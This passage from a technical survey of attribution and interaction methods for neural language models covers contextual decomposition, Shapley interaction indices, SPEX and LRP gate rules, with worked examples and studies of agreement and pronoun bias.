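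The best evidence against running phrases alone comes from an LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained to make that method fail. They added isolated words with inverted labels to the SST training data. The network's accuracy on sentences did not change, but the correlation for scores from running phrases alone fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. Ordinary training doesn't include inverted labels, so this result shows that the method can fail, not that it commonly does. The advantage of sampling is larger on BERT, a transformer, where the phrase correlation is 0.66 for SOC, 0.49 for the phrase alone and 0.31 for CD.

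Sampling neighbours also worked much better than replacing them with padding. The correlations rose with the number of samples and with the size of the sampled region, then levelled off. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that words mostly interact with nearby words.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the trust ranking of Singh and colleagues, which measures plausibility, with new participants. For BERT on SST, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked significantly above CD and above running the phrase alone through the model (p < $10^{-6}$). In one TACRED example, SCD with ACD's clustering loop identified "a sister" followed by a person's name as the pattern for siblings, and CD did not.

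### What an average leaves out

"Good" adds 0.084 to the score of "not good", but its SOC score in the example is 0.420, so the SOC score is the wrong measure of what "good" did in this sentence. Jin and colleagues accept this, and note that context independence turns the task into global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. They argue that a hierarchy makes context-independent scores useful for explaining a single prediction too.

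The argument works reasonably well for trees. Larger phrases have less context left to sample, and the score of the whole sentence involves no sampling. The bottom of the tree therefore shows what each word usually does, and the top shows what the network did with this sentence. Negation is visible because "good" has its usual positive score at the bottom. A plain list of word scores has no upper levels, so CD or occlusion would be a better choice for it, depending on whether the reader wants interactions included.

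SOC scores also depend on the language model. If the language model always put "good" after "not", the SOC score of "not" would be −0.750 instead of −0.381, even with the same classifier. SOC also takes far more computation than CD. With 20 samples, it needs up to 40 forward passes per phrase, or up to 8,400 for all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence, while CD needs 210 runs.

### Measuring interactions from outside the network

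Other researchers avoid the question of how to split a gate by working only with the network's outputs. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs. With $v(A)$ again the score when only the words in $A$ are present, the index for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(T-|A|-2)!}{(T-1)!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i,j\}) - v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A \cup \{j\}) + v(A)\big].$$

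The bracketed term is the interaction when the words in $A$ are also present, and the sum averages it over all possible contexts. HEDGE, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a local version of this index. Its contexts are copies of the sentence with some words blanked out, so it can be computed without a language model, but the result still applies only to that sentence.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages over random orderings of the inputs instead. For pairwise interactions, it gives each word the score it has by itself and divides the rest of the output among the pairs, so the scores add up to the network's output minus its output on the blank input. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the older index lacks this property.

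The interaction between "very" and "good" in "not very good" shows how much the choice of context matters:

| Measure | Interaction of "very" and "good" |
|---|---|
| Outputs with "not" blanked out | +0.272 |
| Outputs with "not" present | +0.022 |
| Shapley interaction index | +0.147 |
| Shapley Taylor index | +0.188 |
| CD | +0.174 |

"Not" nearly closes the gate through which "very" would have strengthened "good", so almost no interaction between "very" and "good" remains. CD's figure and the two indices all fall between the two measured values, but none of the three is the correct value for an unspecified context.

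Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the score of word $i$, and the second measures how much word $j$ contributed to that score. For single input values $x_i$ and $x_j$ and a zero baseline,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = x_i x_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 S(\alpha\beta x)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta,$$

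where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are just positions along the path from the baseline. All the terms, including a main effect for each word, add up to the change in the score. On "not good", the method gives −0.125 for each of the two orders of the pair, with main effects of −0.431 for "not" and +0.384 for "good". The total is the correct −0.297, but the interaction is only −0.251, because the method follows one path between the blank input and the sentence and never visits the inputs with a single word present.

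Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". A transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The method requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they first replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, a step that is unnecessary for an LSTM's sigmoid and tanh.

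They also found that several negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively, because each one matters less when the others are there. Tsang and colleagues object to using such a number as an explanation: a reader who sees a positive score for "bad" and "awful" together will misunderstand it. Their method, Archipelago, separates the two jobs. It detects an interaction by squaring the bracket in the Shapley formula and averaging over only two contexts, the full sentence and the blank one, and then merges overlapping pairs into groups. It scores each group by its effect in an otherwise blank input:

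$$\phi(I) = S(x_I) - S(x_\varnothing).$$

This is close to running the phrase alone, except that the words keep their positions and blank tokens replace the other words. On BERT, the correlation with SST's phrase labels, using only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.794 for SOC, 0.742 for SCD, 0.286 for the Shapley Taylor index and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. The last two methods measure interactions, whereas the labels measure sentiment, so their low correlations are weak evidence against them. For example, "not bad" has a strongly positive interaction in the one-cell network but a negative score.

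A table in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists CD and SCD as satisfying none of six standard axioms. One of these, implementation invariance, requires equal explanations for networks with equal outputs on all inputs. CD fails it because it uses the gates, which can differ between such networks. This is a defect when explaining what a network's outputs depend on, but not when explaining how a particular network computed them.

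### Interactions in large language models

Testing all pairs is feasible for a sentence, but testing all groups of up to five words in a long document is not. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction indices. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negation.

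SPEX writes the model's output, as a function of which words are masked, as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group of words. For "not good", the term for the pair is −0.092, a quarter of the pair's interaction of −0.369. In a long text, nearly all terms are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, so it can find the large terms by decoding the outputs instead of searching every group. Kang and colleagues found that the resulting formula predicts outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than single-word scores do.

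With 100 inputs, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When a group of words had a large term, the groups formed by removing one word also had large terms in more than 80% of cases on the sentiment and image-captioning tasks examined. Decision trees learn these nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The regularity is also encouraging for ACD's strategy of growing phrases one word at a time, though Butler and colleagues did not test for it in LSTMs.

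Both methods measure faithfulness on texts with about half of the words randomly removed. These texts are even less like ordinary sentences than those occlusion produces, so a good fit to them doesn't guarantee a good account of the original sentence. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a different problem with SPEX's evaluation on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The human annotations list the relevant text without showing how the pieces combine, while SPEX outputs combinations, so agreement with the annotations can't confirm that the model combines the facts as SPEX reports.

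## Contextual decomposition of agreement and pronouns in language models

CD can measure how a network's biases contribute while it processes a real sentence, because it gives the bias a separate share of every gate and candidate update. SPEX and the Shapley indices can't do this, though they can measure the network's output on a blank input. Jumelet and colleagues used a version of CD, which they call generalised contextual decomposition, to study a language model, a network that predicts the next word. They examined why it gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets", or "he" a higher probability than "she".

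### Choosing which products count

The original CD uses a fixed rule to decide which of the 15 products in the memory update go to $\beta$. Jumelet and colleagues let the user choose these products. Each choice, called an interaction set, represents a hypothesis about where a prediction comes from. They test it by checking whether the resulting $\beta$ alone favours the right word.

The table shows the original rule and the three sets they used most. Each row gives a share of the gate, then the part of the signal that share multiplies.

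| Gate × signal | Products | Original CD | Phrase | Phrase without biases | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | 2 | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| Context × phrase | 2 | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| Bias × phrase | 2 | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ |
| Phrase × bias | 1 | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ |
| Bias × bias | 1 | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ within the phrase | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ |
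| Context × bias | 1 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| Anything × context | 6 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |

In the "biases only" set, every word counts as context. $\beta$ starts with the network's initial state and only the biases add to it, although the words still affect how much of it passes through the gates.

The important change is in the second row. When the context only gates the phrase's content, the phrase now gets the credit. Jumelet and colleagues took this idea from the signal-take-all rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. In the notation used for the original CD, the recursion for the phrase set simplifies to

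$$\beta_t^c = f_t \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i_t \odot P_g + P_i \odot B_g + B_i \odot B_g,$$

where the last term applies only while the current word is in the phrase. The complete gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ now multiply the phrase's stored and new content.

In the one-cell network, this moves the product −0.369 from $\gamma$ to $\beta$ when "good" is the phrase. The score of "good" falls from +0.453 to +0.084. "Not" stays at −0.381, because its effect on the gate multiplies a signal from outside the phrase, and "not good" stays at −0.297. The interaction becomes

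$$-0.297 - (-0.381 + 0.084) = 0.$$

These scores are the same as the cell decomposition's. The network hasn't changed, but its negation now appears as a weak score for "good" instead of as an interaction. The convention determines where an interaction appears, so a zero interaction under this set isn't evidence that two words don't interact.

The new convention is better for other purposes. In the earlier example, where a full stop makes the network forget most of "not good", the phrase set gives the phrase −0.059, the network's actual score, instead of −0.297. This suits a study of agreement, which measures how much information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb.

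Jumelet and colleagues average over all orderings and also split the output gate. Their formula for the output multiplies the phrase's part of the memory by only the phrase and bias shares of the output gate. This fits poorly with their gating change, which was meant to account for the words between subject and verb. The output gate is an obvious way for those words to affect the output, but the formula leaves out their share.

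### Singular and plural verbs

The language model comes from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* by Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), who found that such networks reliably predict agreement between distant words, even in nonsensical sentences. The English model has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and was trained on Wikipedia text. In a two-layer network, CD also passes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the first layer to the second.

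The test sentences come from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). A typical one is "The boys near the car greet", where the distracting noun "car" differs in number from the subject. There are 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural.

Jumelet and colleagues first computed each word's contribution as a fraction of the verb's full score, averaged over sentences. A plural verb gets its largest contribution from its plural subject. A singular subject contributes relatively little to a singular verb, which instead gets strong contributions from words without grammatical number.

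They then checked how often $\beta$, with the subject as the phrase, gives the correct verb a higher score than the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of sentences for each interaction set.

| Subject, then other noun | Full network | Subject | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
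| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular, name | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| Plural, name | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The biases favour the singular verb in nearly every sentence with a second noun or a name, whether the subject is singular or plural. A plural subject's contribution alone is almost always enough to predict the right verb, and is more reliable than the full network when the other noun is singular. A singular subject's contribution alone is less accurate than the full network in most rows of the table. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network uses default reasoning, predicting a singular verb unless the subject provides enough evidence for a plural one. They report similar results for a second language model.

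The full network does worst when a person's name follows a plural subject, as in "The women near John remember". Jumelet (2020) tested three transformers with *diagNNose*, a software library for generalised CD, and found that these sentences were also difficult for them, with accuracy ranging from 32.4% to 88.4%.

Word frequency does not explain the singular default, because the plural forms of the test verbs occur more than five times as often as the singular forms in the training text. The final layer's bias is therefore higher on average for plural verbs, which counteracts the singular default in the gates. Leaving out this bias raises the subject's accuracy in the first row from 73.3% to 91.3% and lowers the accuracy of the biases in the second row from 32.7% to 7.7%.

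The last column needs more caution than the others, because it doesn't show what the network would do with its biases set to zero. If the sigmoid's constant 0.5 counts with the bias, removing the bias's share also removes the gate's resting value. Even in the one-cell network, which has no biases, the set without biases then gives "good" a score of $-0.408 \times 0.905 = -0.369$ after "not". The column also depends heavily on the orderings, and with the bias always first, the first two rows fall from 69.7% and 100% to 7.7% and 65.7%. Singular subjects do much worse than plural ones under both conventions, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

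### Testing the singular default by intervention

Jumelet and colleagues call these comparisons pruning, but each column compares parts of the same forward pass, with nothing removed from the network. Two other studies did change the network, using the same model and the same kinds of sentences.

Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and found two whose removal sharply reduced agreement accuracy. Removing one lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. Removing the other lowered it from 87.2% to 54.2% when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. The network therefore actively stores the singular when a plural noun follows the subject, which it would not need to do if the singular were purely a default.

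Some evidence suggests a singular default when the two nouns have the same number. Removing the plural unit lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% when both nouns are plural, while removing the singular unit lowers it by less than ten points when both are singular. But this difference disappears in similar sentences with an adverb before the verb, where both losses are below ten points.

The more direct test is in Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They fixed the candidate updates at both nouns to their average values over all sentences, which blocks the main route for number information. Accuracy fell close to chance, at 51% and 54% for two sentence types. Their figures for the separate conditions imply that the network then chose the singular verb 61% to 70% of the time, regardless of the nouns.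 This supports a singular preference in the network's behaviour, but a much weaker one than the biases-only column suggests. (Some number information may also remain, since they left the gates at the two nouns unchanged.)

Lu and colleagues suggest the opposite default. They found that influence from singular subjects was more concentrated on one path through the network, and thought this might be because the more frequent plural verb forms serve as a "default signal". Lakretz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why agreement across a distracting noun is harder with singular subjects than with plural ones. Neither study tested its explanation. The final layer's bias is consistent with both explanations, so the network may well have opposite defaults in different places.

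It is also unclear whether the result holds for other networks. In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) trained new LSTMs of the same size on English and Dutch and checked whether a subject's generalised CD score was higher for the correct verb than for the wrong one. In simple English sentences, it was higher for 93.3% of singular subjects but only 35.7% of plural ones, which looks like a singular default.

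The English network's output shows no such default. It chose the right verb for 92.7% of singular and 96.3% of plural subjects. When a distracting noun had the other number, it was right for only 54.8% of singular subjects but 93.3% of plural ones, so it wrongly chose the plural more often than the singular. In Dutch, the subject's score favoured the correct verb about equally often for singular and plural subjects (65.4% and 58.6%). Kersten and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The interaction set may be partly responsible, because it assigns some bias products to the subject, and these could favour the singular whatever the subject is.

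Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the original English model and found that "the" often gets as much relevance as the noun after it, although "the" is not marked for number. This fits the strong contributions from words without number in the CD analysis. Hao also found that, across ten sentence types, the network was more accurate on those where the subject more often had the largest relevance (correlation 0.65). The network still depends on identifying the subject, whatever default it has.

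### "He" and "she"

Unlike agreement, pronoun choice often has no single correct answer. After "The father likes the woman, because", both "he" and "she" are possible, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether the network connects each pronoun with the right person. An attribution can show whether "father" contributes more to "he" and "woman" more to "she".

Jumelet and colleagues built 500 sentences for each of the four combinations of male and female subjects and objects. One collection uses words with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other uses job titles that are only stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scores higher than "she". The columns for the subject leave out the final layer's bias.

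| Subject, object | Definite gender: full network | Definite gender: subject | Job titles: full network | Job titles: subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 93.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 77.4 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 0.8 | 84.6 | 75.6 |

When people's genders are definite, the network connects the pronouns to the right people. When the subject and object have different genders, it slightly favors the subject's gender, although the object is closer to the pronoun.

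The default pronoun is masculine, since the biases alone favour "he" in every sentence. Without the final layer's bias, they still favour "he" in 84.8% to 98.0% of sentences, depending on the condition. The final layer's bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which by itself makes "he" about five times as likely. "He" is also nearly four times as frequent in the training text, so the masculine default agrees with word frequency, while the singular default contradicts it. When Jumelet and colleagues include the final layer's bias, a female subject's contribution is often too small to outweigh it. With two women in the sentence, $\beta$ for the subject then favours "he" 77.2% of the time, although the full network almost always favours "she".

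Female words also appear more strongly connected to "she" than male words to "he". Jumelet and colleagues attribute this to the male default, which leaves less for male words to contribute. Part of the difference may arise because they divide each contribution by the pronoun's full score, and the larger bias for "he" makes the same contribution a smaller fraction of that score.

For job titles, they conclude that the network treats stereotypically male jobs as male but does not treat stereotypically female ones as female. However, the full network's preference for "he" falls from 100% to 84.6% when both jobs are stereotypically female, so the stereotype has some effect. The subject's scores are harder to interpret because the phrase set includes bias products and the biases favour "he", so a score for "nurse" that leans towards "he" could come partly from those products. The set without biases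 would help to separate the word's effect from that of the biases, but they report it only for agreement.

### How an LSTM learns to combine words

Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, used CD to study how interactions develop during training. They kept the original rule for $\beta$ and measured the interaction between two groups of words $A$ and $B$ as

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} \rVert}.$$

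They call this decompositional interdependence. For "not good" in the one-cell network, it is $0.369/0.297 = 1.24$. The phrase set of Jumelet and colleagues would make it zero, so that set would be useless here. Because of the division, two groups with opposite effects can also get a high value simply when their total is small.

On English text, the interaction between two words generally falls as they get further apart. Among pairs the same number of words apart, it also tends to fall as syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links between them, increases. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" is one link from "questions" and two from "asked". The trend suggests that the network combines words partly along grammatical lines. But grammatically close words also tend to occur together, and Saphra and Lopez controlled for this only roughly, by separating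 classes such as nouns from classes such as determiners.

To see how such interactions arise, they trained LSTMs on a million random symbols containing a rule like "either … or". An opening symbol, followed by a span of fixed length, always led to a closing symbol. In one version of the data, the spans also appeared frequently outside the rule, so the network could learn them separately. In the other, they appeared only inside it.

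The network with familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol faster, but failed when the test used new spans. CD suggests that it had still learned the rule, and had not just memorized whole sequences. When the phrase was only the opening symbol, its contribution favoured the closing symbol even with new spans, and did so earlier in training than in the other network. The interaction between the opening symbol and the span was also higher with familiar spans, and grew during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using short sequences they already know as scaffolding for longer patterns.

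Faster learning alone would not have supported this conclusion, because familiar spans produce smaller error gradients, which interfere less with learning the rule. Saphra and Lopez therefore rely on the interactions, which are reasonable evidence that the network ties the opening symbol to the span. The evidence that it also learned the general rule is weaker, because it depends on a CD score for a network whose predictions failed. Memorized random sequences may also behave differently from phrases in a natural language.

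### Word endings in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish

In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) applied CD to letters rather than words. They wanted to know whether networks that process a word letter by letter to predict its grammatical features use the same letters as linguists do. In the Spanish adjective "económicas", for example, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" the plural.

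They compared a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the word once in each direction, with a convolutional network. They extended CD to the convolutional network much as Singh and colleagues did for images, but kept the average over orderings for the ReLU. They checked this extension by adding to the Spanish words an artificial letter that perfectly identified singular ones. CD gave this letter the highest score every time. They did not repeat the check on the LSTM.

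For 755 word-feature pairs, they compared the highest-scoring letters with a manual segmentation. The two agreed at least half the time for almost every model and setting. When they considered only consecutive letters and accepted either of the two best candidates, agreement rose to between 76% and 93%. Two random guesses would find a one-letter marker in a ten-letter word 20% of the time, so the networks have found many of the same patterns as the manual segmentation.

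Agreement with linguists measures how plausible an explanation is, and some explanations that disagree with linguists may still describe the network accurately. In the Finnish "olivat" ("were"), the "i" marks the past tense, but the LSTM's highest-scoring letter is "v". The ending "vat" marks the third person plural, and across Finnish past-tense verbs the LSTM often combines letters from the two endings. A network can predict the tense correctly from such a combination, even though a linguist would keep the endings separate.

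Godin and colleagues also examined how the convolutional network handles exceptions. The Spanish verb form "gusta" ends in "a" but is not feminine. CD gives the final "a" a positive score for the feminine and the stem "gust" a negative one, which prevents the wrong label. To test whether this pattern was general, they compared 199 non-feminine words ending in "a" that the network labelled correctly with 44 that it wrongly labelled feminine. The strongest positive scores did not differ between the groups (p = 1.000), and the difference in the strongest negative scores was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.070). The explanation is therefore plausible for "gusta" but not established for exceptions in general.

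## How layer-wise relevance propagation passes through gates

Contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for each phrase, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every word of a sentence with one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass divides the class score into shares of relevance, layer by layer, and a word's relevance is the sum of the shares assigned to the components of its embedding.

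Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for networks without recurrent connections, and its best-known uses are in image classification. Arras and colleagues mention in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that it helped researchers discover that a copyright tag in a standard set of photographs was correlated with the class "horse". The image classifiers in that work consist mostly of weighted sums and activation functions. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, so LRP needed a new rule, and researchers proposed several.

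### Weighted sums, biases and activation functions

Conservation requires a neuron to pass on all the relevance it receives, but doesn't determine how to divide that relevance among the neuron's inputs. For a weighted sum, LRP divides the relevance in proportion to what each input added. Hao explains this with a person who has two part-time jobs. If the jobs pay 600 and 400 before tax and the person keeps 800 after tax, 480 of the 800 comes from the first job and 320 from the second. The tax can be any function of the total without affecting the split.

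Suppose that neuron $k$ computes the sum $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $a_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is a weight and $b_k$ is a bias. The epsilon rule passes neuron $j$ the share

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ is a stabiliser that keeps the denominator away from zero. If two inputs add 2 and −1.99, their sum is only 0.01, so without a stabiliser a relevance of 1 would split into 200 and −199. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shares are 182 and −181, and about 9% of the relevance is lost. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the shares are only 9.5 and −9.5, but 95% of the relevance is lost.

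The bias also gets a share, which goes no further because there is no layer below the bias. If two inputs add 2 and −0.5 and the bias adds 0.5, a relevance of 1 splits into 1 and −0.25 for the inputs and 0.25 for the bias. The word scores then add up to the class score only approximately. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, leave the bias's share with the bias by default, but they also tried dividing the shares of the bias and the stabiliser equally among the inputs. This makes conservation exact, and in the example the two inputs get 1.125 and −0.125. But it also gives some relevance to an input with a value of zero, which added nothing to the sum.

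An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged.

The backward pass usually starts with the score of one class, with all other classes set to zero. It can also start with the difference between two scores. To study verb agreement after "The keys on the table", Hao starts with the score of "are" and the negative of the score of "is". The relevances explain the network's preference between the two verbs, which is what the test measures.

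### Four rules for a gate and a signal

Suppose a gate multiplies a signal, and their product has relevance $R_p$. The gate's value $a_g$ is the output of the sigmoid, and the signal's value $a_s$ is the output of the tanh.

The signal-take-all rule, from the 2017 paper by Arras and colleagues, assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product, and therefore the signal, receives little relevance from the layer above. Poerner and colleagues describe this as treating gates as weights that change from step to step rather than as neurons.

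The proportional rule comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017), in which Ding, Liu and colleagues applied LRP to a Chinese–English translation network built from gated recurrent units. They used it to analyse mistakes, such as a sentence in which the network repeated "history" four times. The relevances pointed to the preceding English word "the" as well as to two Chinese words, so the repetition didn't come only from attending to the wrong part of the source sentence.

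*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, listed the half rule as one of several options. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras and colleagues) added a version of the proportional rule that uses absolute values.

| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ |
| Proportional | $\frac{a_g}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ | $\frac{a_s}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ |
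| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert a_g\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert + \lvert a_s\rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert a_s\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert + \lvert a_s\rvert} R_p$ |
| Half | $\frac12 R_p$ | $\frac12 R_p$ |

All four conserve relevance at the product. Ding and colleagues give no reason for dividing a product the way LRP divides a sum, and it is hard to think of a good one. The factors of a product, unlike the terms of a sum, are not amounts of the same thing. A gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.4 produce 0.2, as do a gate of 0.25 and a signal of 0.8, but the proportional rule gives the gate 56% of the relevance in the first case and 24% in the second.

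### "Not good" under each rule

In the one-cell network, the score of −0.297 is the old memory, −0.381, plus the gated candidate for "good", 0.084. The epsilon rule without a stabiliser gives each term exactly the amount it added. Under signal-take-all, "good" gets the whole 0.084. The old memory is the product of a gate and the candidate for "not", so "not" gets the whole −0.381.

The half rule gives "good" a relevance of only 0.042 and sends the other 0.042 to the gate. The gate's only input was the memory after "not", so the relevance of that memory becomes $-0.381 + 0.042 = -0.339$. Half of this, −0.170, goes to "not". The other half goes to the first input gate, which had the value 0.5 before the network had read anything. Because that gate has no input to pass relevance to, its −0.170 stays there.

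| Rule | "not" | "good" | Left in the first gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | −0.381 | +0.084 | 0 |
| Proportional | −1.086 | +0.076 | +0.713 |
| Absolute | −0.225 | +0.076 | −0.148 |
| Half | −0.170 | +0.042 | −0.170 |

Each row sums to −0.297, apart from rounding, but only signal-take-all assigns the whole score to words. The half rule assigns more than half of the score to a gate that no word influenced.

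The half rule also gives "not" positive credit for the second gate. "Not" lowered the score by 0.369 by closing that gate, but the gate's relevance is half of what still got through, which is positive. The proportional and absolute rules produce the same error on a smaller scale. Any rule that divides the product gives the gate part of what passed through it, and that amount can be very different from the change the gate caused.

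The proportional rule's −1.086 for "not" has another cause, a small denominator. At the first step, the gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.762, so they sum to only −0.262. Dividing by this sum gives the candidate 291% of the relevance and the gate −191%. If the candidate were exactly −0.5, the rule would divide by zero.

It is somewhat unclear which values belong in these formulas. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* writes the proportional and absolute rules with symbols that elsewhere in the paper denote the weighted sums before the sigmoid and the tanh. The other papers, like this report, use the values after these functions are applied.

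### The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all

Arras and colleagues also justify signal-take-all with deep Taylor decomposition. This technique treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs, finds a nearby point where the function is zero, and approximates the function linearly around that point. Each input's relevance is its term in the approximation.

Let $r_g$ and $r_s$ be the weighted sums inside the gate and the signal. The relevance of their product is modelled as

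$$\hat R(r_g, r_s) = \sigma(r_g)\tanh(r_s)\,C,$$

where the constant $C$ stands for the rest of the network. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function is zero only where $r_s = 0$. The nearest such point keeps the gate's sum at $r_g$ and moves the signal's sum to 0. From there, the linear terms are

$$\text{gate: } \sigma'(r_g)\tanh(0)\,C\,(r_g - r_g) = 0, \qquad \text{signal: } \sigma(r_g)\tanh'(0)\,C\,r_s = \sigma(r_g)\,r_s\,C.$$

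The gate gets nothing, as signal-take-all requires. But the signal's term contains $r_s$ where the function contains $\tanh(r_s)$, and the two differ once tanh flattens out. For "good", with $r_s = 1.5$ and $C = 1$, the linear term is 0.139 and the true value is 0.084. With $r_s = 3$, the linear term is about three times the true value. Signal-take-all still assigns the true value to the signal. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is exact only if the signal uses the identity function or a ReLU instead of tanh.

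The choice of the zero point matters more than this mismatch. Choosing the nearest zero point sets the gate's reference value to its observed value, 0.092, which gives the whole product to the signal. With a reference of 0.5, the interaction of −0.369 would be left over. The argument is therefore a good explanation of what signal-take-all assumes, but not a proof that the assumption is right.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive a different rule by the same technique. They expand the product $x_1x_2$ of two positive numbers around the point $(a, a)$, which gives the terms $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ approaches zero, the ratio of the terms approaches $x_1 : x_2$, which is the proportional rule. But both terms also shrink to zero, so the approximation that yields this ratio accounts for none of the product. Their preferred version first rescales each factor to between 0 and 1 using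 its smallest and largest values.

### The backward pass through a whole LSTM

With signal-take-all, the rules combine into a short algorithm for an LSTM. Hao writes it out in full. The final output gets the relevance $R(h_T) = w \odot h_T$, and since the output gate takes nothing and the identity rule covers the tanh, $R(c_T) = R(h_T)$. Then, for each word from the last to the first:

1. Divide the memory's relevance between the new content and the old memory, in proportion to what each added:
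$$R(g_t) = \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{c_t} \odot R(c_t), \qquad \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t} \odot R(c_t) \text{ for the old memory.}$$
2. Apply the epsilon rule to the sum inside the candidate, $W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g$. The word gets one part, the previous output $h_{t-1}$ another, and the bias keeps the rest.
3. Add the relevance of $h_{t-1}$ to that of the old memory. The total is $R(c_{t-1})$.

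The division in the first step is element by element. The third step is needed because the memory affects later time steps both directly, through the forget gate, and indirectly, through the output that enters the next candidate. A word can therefore get credit for changing a later candidate, but not for changing a gate. The cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam never gives a word credit for changing a later candidate.

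#### How relevance fades through the forget gates

Arras and colleagues work out what happens over many steps in a simplified LSTM whose candidates depend only on the current word. Let $m = R(c_T)/c_T$ be the final memory's relevance per unit of content. The last candidate gets $i_T \odot g_T \odot m$ and the old memory gets $f_T \odot c_{T-1} \odot m$. One step earlier, the factor $c_{T-1}$ cancels, and the candidate gets $f_T \odot i_{T-1} \odot g_{T-1} \odot m$. Every further step adds a forget gate:

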